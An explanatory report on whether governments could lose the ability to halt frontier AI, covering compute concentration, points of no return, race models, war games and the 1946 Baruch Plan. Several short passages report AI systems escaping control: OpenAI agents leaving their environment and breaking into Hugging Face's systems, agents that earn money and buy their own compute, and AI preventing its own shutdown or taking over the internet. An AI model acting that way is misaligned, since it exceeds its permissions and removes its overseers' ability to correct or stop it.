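# When States Lose the Ability to Halt AI: Competition, Lobbying, Dependence and Treaty-Making

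## What it means to lose the ability to halt AI

Most advocates of a halt to artificial intelligence (AI) mean a stop to the development of AI systems more capable than today's. Existing systems would keep running. To last, a halt would need the governments of the leading AI countries to impose it together, since if one country stopped alone, its rivals could continue. Some researchers argue that governments have the power to impose a halt now but could lose it through the spread of AI chips, better training methods, the political influence of AI companies or dependence on their products. The point of no return is the moment after which no one can achieve a halt, even if people want one.

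The question spread beyond specialists in the summer of 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The letter urged Washington to back an international framework that could slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the AI commentator Zvi, reprinted the text and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed it. The signatories wrote that society may need "the option to buy time". Having that option does not oblige anyone to slow AI development, but a slowdown must be possible when someone wants one.

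### What a halt would stop and what it would leave running

The argument that a halt is feasible rests on the difference between training an AI model and running one. Training builds the model by adjusting its parameters, the many billions of numbers that determine its behaviour. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Both need computing power, or compute, and researchers measure the compute used in a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Peter Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (specialised chips) to train, while a cluster of only a few can run it. To stop training, a government therefore has to find and watch large industrial sites, but to stop people from running a model they already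 have, it must watch almost any well-equipped server room.

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that favours a halt. Under the regime in the paper, states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute (a training threshold), move all but small clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that makes the threshold easier to get around, and check one another's compliance. Inference on existing models would continue.

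A ban on large training runs alone would spare a good part of the industry. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, estimates that in 2025 OpenAI used about half of its compute to serve its roughly one billion users and the other half for research and training. In 2024 most of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other labs. Much of the research could therefore continue under such a ban, and research lowers the compute that the next model needs.

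The permission to keep using existing models also depends on those models not being catastrophically dangerous. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe directly, could substantially help to develop a model that would, or could be modified to do either. Barnett places existing systems below this line, but the margin may be thin. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, wrote in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet. If that is anywhere near right, a halt that governments agree on in late 2027 would have to cover inference too, and would be much harder than a halt today.

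Some developers also publish their models' parameters, or weights, after which anyone with the hardware can run the model and no one can recall it. The weights of the top open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Since January 2026, these models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months on the index in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A halt would therefore leave models only slightly weaker than the best closed ones permanently in circulation.

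Pacing is a milder measure than a halt, slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Amodei, who proposes it, says it "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Companies would take enough time to align their models, that is, to make them reliably pursue the aims their makers intend, and outside evaluators would confirm the result. As Barnett points out, a state needs largely the same machinery to slow or steer AI as to stop it, because it must be able to monitor training within its borders and its rivals must be able to check its compliance. The exception is a government that accepts much lower assurance, for instance by relying on legal liability. Someone who opposes a halt but wants governments to enforce a pace therefore has nearly the same stake in preserving the option of a halt as someone who supports one.

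### Who builds frontier AI and where the computing power sits

The five developers with the most compute are all American or American-owned. Epoch AI's compute estimates for December 2025 are in units of the Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

| Developer | Compute in use (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
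| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The middle estimates for the five frontier labs add up to the equivalent of about 6 million H100s. Chipmakers had by then sold the equivalent of around 20 million, and the five labs probably used less than half of what was running, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The rest probably serves smaller developers, recommendation systems such as those behind social media feeds, and models for biology, robotics or video. An authority enforcing a halt would have to monitor that hardware too, since much of it could in principle train a frontier model.

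Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The United States and China thus have about four-fifths of it on their own territory, which is probably the best single reason to think a halt is still physically possible.

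The picture is less clear at the level of individual data centers. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that more than 60 very large AI data centers, running or under construction in July 2026, represent about 27% of deployed AI compute, and that China has three of the top 60. Barnett says the vast majority of AI chips, weighted by performance, are in relatively few large data centers, but Liang's figures imply that this must mean many more than 60. Any inventory would also become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the past year's sales make up more than half of all the AI compute ever sold.

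### When it becomes too late

Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued that people who plan against AI risk should care less about the day an AI takes control than about the day they lose the ability to change the outcome, which might come years earlier. Kokotajlo gave three examples. In the first, a lab has a superhuman AI that it keeps confined, but nobody knows how to make it safe, and competitors will finish their own before anyone can persuade them to stop. In the second, weak AI systems spread through the economy and earn so much money that the political opposition to slowing down becomes too strong to overcome. In the third, AI is good only at persuasion, and has damaged public debate so badly that no government will take the risk seriously. Only the first example involves an AI that could take over, since in the other two people lose the ability to change the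 outcome for political reasons while AI is still fairly weak.

A commenter on the post objected that a point of no return exists only relative to a set of possible interventions. For example, a strong net can save a falling ball later in its fall than a weak one can. Kokotajlo agreed, but answered that the post had already tied the idea to a "we", a group with a certain influence to lose. I think the objection makes the concept more useful if we specify the group and its possible interventions. For a halt, the group is the major governments, and their interventions are limited to what they can jointly detect and enforce. Two countries may then still be able to halt AI together when no country can do so alone.

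Barnett defines the option to restrain as governments' capacity to impose sufficient restrictions if they came to believe that further frontier development posed unacceptable risks. A government can have this option without wanting to use it. Barnett concedes that nobody can say when governments would lose the option. No one knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before its developer has trained it, so governments may recognise a threshold only after crossing it. Barnett concludes that they should act early. Taken alone, that reasoning would justify precaution at any time, and it supports the paper's less demanding measures, such as recording where chips are, more strongly than it supports a halt.

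In *AI Timelines and Points of no return* (2025), Gabriel Alfour distinguishes between a hard and a soft point of no return. At the hard point, AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. At the soft point, people could still turn them off but no longer want to, because the systems have become too entangled with the economy, the military, geopolitics or people's private lives. Alfour expects the soft point to come first and thinks it would be about as hard to recover from as the hard one.

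In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes something close to the hard point: "self-sovereign" agents beyond human control that earn money and buy their own computing power. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused parts of its frontier development, so the people in charge could still slow it down. Evidence for the soft point is thinner. A commenter on Alfour's essay recalled that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it for paying customers because the public liked it. This shows customer loyalty to a product, which is very different from a state being unable to bring itself to switch off its own systems.

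### Impossible, costly or merely unwanted

"A halt can't happen" may mean that no government action would work, however drastic. In Barnett's example, a single consumer GPU is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. It may also mean that a halt would work but require large sacrifices. If states did not trust the devices that monitor chips, they might have to switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival countries confirm it, which would also mean giving up the benefits of existing AI. Investors would lose heavily even in a milder halt, given that five technology companies' capital spending came to 2.3% of US economic output over the first nine months of 2026, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

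Often, though, the phrase means only that the people in power do not want a halt now. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". The newsletter writer Alberto concluded from these responses, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, that no slowdown would happen. That may well be a sound forecast of what the two leaders will choose, but it is not evidence about what their governments could do if they chose otherwise.

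Amodei (2026) also conflates being unable to halt AI with not wanting to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI brings great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. The benefits and the prospect of safety are reasons not to want a halt. The concern about authoritarian states is a reason against a halt by democracies alone, and it mostly disappears if China also stops and lets others verify that it has. None of this shows that a joint, verified halt is infeasible. Amodei, whose company would have much to lose from such a halt, adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that safe AI was possible.

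Alfour also described the soft point as a condition in which "there is not enough geopolitical will left" to turn the systems off. A commenter asked how a lack of will could be a point of no return, since will fluctuates. China's leader might decide that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability at nearly all intellectual tasks, has to be stopped, or voters in a democracy might elect an anti-AI government after mass job losses. The events of 2026 lend the objection some support. Amodei, who thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, now wants to slow down. In November the Democrats won both houses of Congress in an election in which many candidates opposed data centers, and Understanding AI reports that the Democrats are expected to put AI regulation near the top of their agenda.

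Alfour replied that the soft point meant institutions so captive that they have no "independent will to govern" left, which is worse than a passing public mood. Public opinion can change in a month, but acting on the change requires legislators who are free to offend the industry and officials who can judge its claims without its help. Alfour believes that institutions have already lost much of this independence, and that no G20 country could now take up a ban on its own and lead others to it. The commenter thought several still could. Neither offered a test, but an obvious one is whether a government can still carry out a decision that the industry opposes and that also hurts the government.

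Even if Alfour is wrong about this, renewed political will only helps if it comes in time. Barnett rates the influence of AI companies and the refusal of states to accept inspections as reversible, but continued progress in training methods as almost impossible to reverse. A political obstacle that lasts five years may therefore do permanent damage by delaying a halt until the technology has advanced too far to stop.

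Four obstacles could leave states unable to halt AI. The first is competition, which the companies themselves complain of. Axios found America's AI leaders converging on the view that progress may soon require a slowdown but that no single lab can slow down alone, and the signatories of the July letter saw the same pressure on countries. The second is regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation towards its own interest and away from the public's. The third is dependence. As armies, ministries and firms come to rely on AI in their daily work, what they would lose through restraint becomes easier to see than the risk it would avert. The fourth is the shrinking time for a treaty. Governments need time to negotiate one and to build the means to verify compliance, and meanwhile chips spread and the compute needed for a dangerous model falls.

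## A formal model of an AI race and when halting alone is futile

Companies or countries that would all prefer a slower race can still each have a reason to speed up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) turned this idea into a small mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice*, and many later models build on it. The model shows how competition makes AI more dangerous. With some additions, it also helps to show how much of the danger goes away if one competitor stops and the others carry on.

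### How a race wears down safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

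Take two teams that know each other's capability, and call the leader's advantage Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about s − Δ. If the follower holds back, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, which is worth s(1 − e) to the follower. Overtaking therefore pays only if

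s − Δ > s(1 − e), or equivalently s > Δ/e.

The leader chooses the highest safety it can have without losing, which is its lead divided by the enmity, Δ/e, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, safety rises to 0.5. The leader wins at either level of enmity, and the follower affects the outcome only because it might overtake. In the second case, the follower could win with a safety of 0.3, which would be worth 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.4), which is also 0.3, so the follower gains nothing by overtaking.

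If one of the two teams drops out, the other has no rival, so it takes complete precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero. A unilateral halt works here because the model assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough. With only two competitors, a unilateral halt can be futile only if the AI is dangerous even when its developer has no rival, which is what most advocates of a halt believe about superintelligence.

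Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and what the teams know. They draw each team's capability at random between 0 and an upper limit, and the higher the limit, the more skill matters compared with risk-taking. With an upper limit of 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Race | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
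|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams usually make a race more dangerous. The exception is a race in which skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. They find that above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. They also find that splitting the same resources among more firms makes the industry faster and riskier.

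More knowledge also raises the danger in the table, because a team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. This would count against verification, which shows rivals what each side is doing. But the result is not robust. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, point out that states may also discover that they are far apart, and then compete less. In their model, a race is usually less risky when everyone's capability is public than when each state knows only its own.

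### A game between two states

After September's Trump-Xi summit, Bharath Reddy observed in *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (The Indian Express) that the pressure to race acts on both companies and countries. But a government can legally bind all the companies on its territory, and nobody can bind governments in the same way.

A simple game between two states illustrates the consequences, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Each state either races or halts. A state gets 1 if it races alone, 0 if only the other state races, and 0.5 if both make the same choice. A catastrophe subtracts 10 from each state's payoff. Its probability is q if one state races and p if both do.

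| Outcome for a state | Formula | q = 2%, p = 4% | q = 8%, p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| It races, the rival halts | 1 − 10q | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| It halts, the rival races | −10q | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Both race | 0.5 − 10p | 0.1 | −0.5 |

With q at 2% and p at 4%, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival halts, racing yields 0.8 and halting yields 0.5. If the rival races, racing yields 0.1 and halting yields −0.2. Both states therefore race and get 0.1, although both would get 0.5 by halting. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to halt gives little assurance, because each state gains by breaking its promise even if it is sure the other will keep its own.

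With q at 8% and p at 10%, a state still does better to race if its rival races, but it now does better to halt if the rival halts (0.5 against 0.2). The game is now a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. It has two stable outcomes, one where both states race and one where both halt. A state does better to halt only if it believes its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If q were 20% and p 22%, that threshold would be about 17%.

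A state that halts while its rival races lowers the chance of catastrophe from p to q, which is worth 10(p − q), but loses 0.5 in position. It benefits only if p − q is more than 5 percentage points. Below that threshold, a unilateral halt is futile for the state that halts. In both columns of the table the difference is 2 points, so the state would gain 0.2 and lose 0.5. The comparison does not depend on the size of q, so a state that thought its rival's race had a 50% chance of ending in catastrophe would still join in if joining raised the risk only to 52%.

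Halting alone can benefit other countries even when it is futile for the state that halts. A fall in risk from 4% to 2% halves the danger for every country in neither camp.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that players race however large the potential catastrophe is. A shared catastrophe enters every player's payoff in the same way, so it cancels out of the decision whether to wait or deploy. In the two-state game, the same cancellation occurs if p equals q and the rival is certain to race. But if the rival might halt, racing creates a danger that would otherwise not exist, and the size of the catastrophe affects the decision again. The paper's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that somebody will build the AI anyway.

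Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, make part of that assumption too. In their model for RAND, an American research organisation, two countries develop AGI either at a baseline pace or at an accelerated pace that neglects risk. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

A and B are the payoffs for arriving first and second, x is the chance that a cautious country beats an accelerating one, and c is the expected cost of the danger. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating against a cautious rival. If c exceeds this gain, mutual caution becomes stable as well. However, the model assumes that one accelerating country is enough to bring the full cost c, so p equals q and a country never gains from caution when its rival accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that strategies would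 change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

### How much trust a joint halt needs

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. They assume, as advocates of an American race do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. If so, rivals would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. A system able to defeat the armies of great powers could also destroy its makers if they lost control of it, and whoever did control it could overturn democracy at home. States that understood these risks would prefer that nobody build superintelligence.

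Yet a state can understand all this and still race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it thinks both outcomes are equally fatal, it builds. An agreement that reduced the chance of China building one to below 10% would reverse the decision, so verification would not have to be perfect. Their illustrative payoffs, after we correct two transposed cells in the table, imply that a state should hold back if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival will too. This threshold depends entirely on the payoffs they chose. In the two-state game, it is 50% when q is 8%, and when q is 2%, a state should race even if it is certain that its rival will hold back.

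A state has to be far more worried about AI to halt alone than to halt alongside a rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a state which wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that one which pauses to work on safety has none. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that each would pause alongside a pausing rival if it considered losing control at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. To pause while the rival races, it would have to consider losing control at least 8.9 times as bad.

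A lead changes these numbers a great deal. If the leader's advantage is 0.2 in the model's units, slightly more than the 0.15 a state gains by dropping its precautions, the leader pauses even against a racing rival once the cost exceeds about 1.4. When both states put the cost between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the laggard races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Above 3.6, the laggard prefers to pause once the leader has paused, so a unilateral pause can produce a joint one. The model probably makes this look too easy, because a pausing state stays in the contest and may still win, whereas a state that really halted would give up more.

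### Races that unfold over time

Real competitors can watch each other and respond, so Abraham and colleagues extend their game to many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Countries can then keep each other cautious by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other cheats. The threat works best when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and cautious development brings greater benefits in the meantime. As AGI becomes more likely to arrive in each round, countries can expect fewer future rounds in which to punish cheating, which is a reason to strike a bargain early.

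Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two profit-seeking firms choose their speed at every moment, from a complete stop to the maximum. Safety research advances steadily in the background at a fraction g of the maximum speed. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm moves beyond what safety research can handle. Fudenberg and Koh construct an equilibrium with pacing when the effective hazard of racing is at least

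(1 − g)(α − β),

where α − β is the rate at which profits grow when both firms advance at full speed. The product is the extra growth that the firms get by racing instead of keeping pace with safety. If full-speed progress raised profits by 4% a year and safety research moved half as fast, the hazard would have to be at least 2% a year. At low hazards, racing is the only equilibrium of the two. At middling hazards both racing and pacing are stable, and at high hazards only pacing is.

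Risk in this model depends only on the more advanced firm. If the leader pauses, the risk falls as safety research catches up, at least until the follower draws level. Halting alone is futile for a firm that is well behind, because it leaves the risk unchanged. In the pacing equilibrium, the leader pauses while the follower keeps running. This equilibrium is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal models, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before the other reacts. Transparency helps here, unlike in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because the firms can respond to what they see.

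*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that gradually learn about a dangerous technology and can deploy it now or wait until they understand it better. The follower risks deploying early only if it is very hostile and close enough to win by doing so. Greater hostility never lowers the shared risk in this model, but the risk does fall if such a follower catches up. Safety research sometimes increases the risk, because states may deploy versions that research has made safer but not safe, and that they would otherwise have avoided.

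### What people do in simulated races

The Anh Han and co-authors model an AI race as a series of repeated choices. In *To regulate or not* (2019), teams must complete several development steps, and at each step they can follow safety procedures or skip them to move faster. Only a team that skips them bears the risk. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds the chance that someone exposes the careless team, after which nobody adopts its product. These models suit faulty products better than shared catastrophes, because a team that stops skipping safety procedures removes all of its own risk.

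In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a similar game in pairs. A safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also gave a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game. Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people made unsafe choices, and their general attitude to risk did not predict how often they did so. The best predictor was whether the rival had just made an unsafe choice.

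The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker. When both players in a pair had just played safe, the effect of race position was barely significant in one of the two fullest regressions (p = 0.048) and not significant in the other (p = 0.113), and these analyses were exploratory. Still, people tended to play safe after the other player did, so one side's restraint may encourage the other's, which the simplest games rule out. However, governments may not behave like paired volunteers.

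War games put people in more realistic roles. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) covers 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Participants play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu. The companies usually ended up racing. They stressed safety to governments but often neglected it internally. Blocs then formed along national lines, and the losing side often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its most advanced AI.

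Good outcomes almost always required competitors to coordinate, and they usually did so only when governments stepped in, for instance by nationalising companies or forming partnerships with them. Even then, players struggled to trust one another and often deceived each other about slowing down. Competing teams often reached the most advanced AI at the same time, whereas most formal models assume a single winner.

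Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is limited. The three people who ran the games also helped design them and write the paper. Only 17 of the 43 games have a completed record form, and many players came from circles already worried about AI risk. The designers also built the game so that companies get ahead of any government that does not act early, which means the governments' slowness is partly an assumption. The games are better evidence of which problems informed people expect than of how likely those problems are.

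### When the follower depends on the leader

Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability independently of the others. In reality, a follower may copy the leader's research, steal its models or rely on its chips. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets among the most common events in games of Intelligence Rising. If followers depend on the leader, a halt by the leader slows them too, and p − q is larger than it looks. Disruptions to the chip supply, however, slowed AI in the games but did not stop it.

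A second reason q might be well below p is that a state whose rival has halted could take more time to make its AI safer, though nothing forces it to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability.

In the two-state game, halting can be worthwhile for the leader even if the follower keeps racing. Suppose that, in the stag hunt with p at 10%, the risk is still 8% if only the leader races but 4% if only the follower does, because the follower has lost its source of ideas and hardware. If the follower races, the leader now gets −0.4 by halting and −0.5 by racing. If the follower halts, the leader gets 0.5 by halting and 0.2 by racing. The leader should therefore halt whatever the follower does. But once the leader has halted, the follower gets 0.6 by racing and only 0.5 by halting, so it races. The leader's halt doesn't bring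 about a joint halt, but it is far from futile, because it cuts the risk from 10% to 4%.

A leader might instead offer the laggard something in return for staying out. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Such a pact can enforce itself, because a laggard that cheated would lose those discoveries. When technological supremacy is very valuable, however, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between leader and laggard.

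### When beliefs about the risk change

States act on the risk they perceive. If both came to believe that q was 8% rather than 2%, the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt, even with no change in the technology or the value of winning. If one state believes in the higher risks and the other in the lower ones, both still race. The less worried state races whatever the other does, and the worried state, seeing this, also races because it expects −0.5 from racing and −0.8 from halting. Halting therefore requires both states to be worried and each to know that the other is.

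Roussel and colleagues believe perceptions are moving in this direction. They cite the open letters of 2023, a poll in which 61% of Americans said AI threatened humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Much of this evidence concerns researchers and the public, whose views are a poor guide to what a president will do. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that the Trump administration has since promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

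Rendall and colleagues also think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should improve safety, both alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race. If they are right about China, the American belief that China will race anyway could do real damage, because in a stag hunt a state that sees its rival racing has good reason to race too.

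## The failed 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it offered to give them up if all countries put the technology under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and tested its own bomb in 1949. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the negotiations as a rare case in which great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology. They are probably the closest historical parallel to a joint halt to AI between rivals who distrust each other.

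### The American plan

Five consultants to the State Department wrote the first version of the plan in about seven weeks. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) is better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the official who oversaw it and the consultants' chairman. The consultants wanted a workable plan before the arms race gained such momentum "that it cannot be stopped".

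The Acheson-Lilienthal Report records a unanimous rejection of the idea most people had at the time, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban. Power stations and bombs need mostly the same mines, refineries and plants, so inspectors would often have to guess what a country meant to do with its material. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors. They would have to know as much as the engineers they watched, because they could not look for a process they had never heard of, and people with that knowledge would not want a job checking for violations.

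The consultants instead proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium, run every plant capable of making bomb material and do its own research. Countries could still run power stations under licence. Inspection would be much easier, because any dangerous plant not run by the Authority would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that none would gain a decisive lead by seizing those on its soil.

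The plan depended on the fact that uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, so whoever controls uranium controls the bomb. Barnard and colleagues wrote that international control would be vastly more difficult if atomic energy could come from clay or iron.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the consultants had not mentioned enforcement because they did not want to suggest distrust of the Soviet Union. Baruch made enforcement central to his plan. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and insisted that no great power be able to veto it in the Security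 Council. His plan would also have returned most mining and refining to private industry.

### Who would disarm first

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty. It would have banned atomic weapons and required countries to destroy their stocks within three months, as the Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946) reported in a cable that evening. The two plans called for similar steps in nearly the opposite order.

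| Stage | American plan | Soviet plan |
|---|---|---|
| First | Countries set up the Authority, which surveys the world's uranium, including Soviet deposits | Countries ban the production and use of atomic weapons |
| Next | The Authority takes control of mines and plants | The United States destroys its bombs |
| Last | The United States stops making bombs and disposes of its stock | Countries agree on inspection and other measures to enforce the ban |

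The order of steps in each plan would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed its uranium and its atomic sites while the United States was still making bombs. Henry Wallace, the US Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviets could bargain only with the secrecy of their research and of their uranium supplies, and that Washington was asking them to give up both before it decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States could have withdrawn halfway through, having given up very little. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its atomic bombs, its main counterweight to the Soviet army in Europe, and received only a promise in return.

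Barnard and colleagues assured their readers that if the plan collapsed at any point during the transition, the United States would still be in a favourable position. The report was public, so the Soviet government could read this assurance too.

A real agreement takes years to carry out, and at each stage one party may gain more than the other by quitting. A model in which two states halt at the same moment leaves this problem out. Inspection caused a similar difficulty. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the United States enough information without seeming to the Soviet Union like a threat to its existence, since a list of atomic sites could also be used to choose targets.

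The public argument was mostly about the veto, which probably mattered less. If a great power broke the treaty, the only real sanction was the threat of war, and other countries could make that threat with or without a Security Council vote.

The Commission adopted Baruch's proposals on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported a "historic agreement" in which the veto over punishments was the only major point of difference. This optimism had some basis, since Gromyko accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority, and in November Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection bodies. But the Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

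### Whether agreement was ever possible

Stalin's papers suggest that the Soviet concessions were mainly tactical. The historian David Holloway, in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, notes that a Soviet scientific adviser warned in October 1946 that his country looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The proposal for inspection bodies followed within weeks. Holloway says Stalin's attention to the talks does not show that he thought an agreement possible or even desirable. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up.

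In October 1946 a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his government wanted to pursue its own policies "without any interference or control from the outside". The aide concluded that the Soviets would not let inspectors in even if the United States stopped making bombs. If the aide was right, a fairer sequence of steps would not have saved the plan.

The Carnegie Endowment (2005) explains Stalin's refusal partly by his being close to having a bomb. That seems to overstate Soviet progress in 1946, when Soviet scientists were still struggling to build their first experimental reactor. It may have mattered more that Stalin expected to catch up and did not seem to fear an arms race.

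American support was also weak. Many officials wanted the bomb as a defence against the Soviet army and expected the United States to be the only country with it for years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviet Union lacked the industry and high-grade uranium to catch up quickly. A government that expects to stay ahead has little reason to make concessions in return for its rival's restraint. By the middle of 1946, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the administration had lost any hope it had for the plan and was negotiating for propaganda.

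Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined" and that better-informed policymaking would probably not have prevented it. Agreement might have required Stalin's death in 1945, military parity between the United States and the Soviet Union, or leaders far more afraid of an arms race. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one. Still, the case shows that a government can adopt a radical proposal as official policy without being willing to make the sacrifices it requires.

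### What was lost for good

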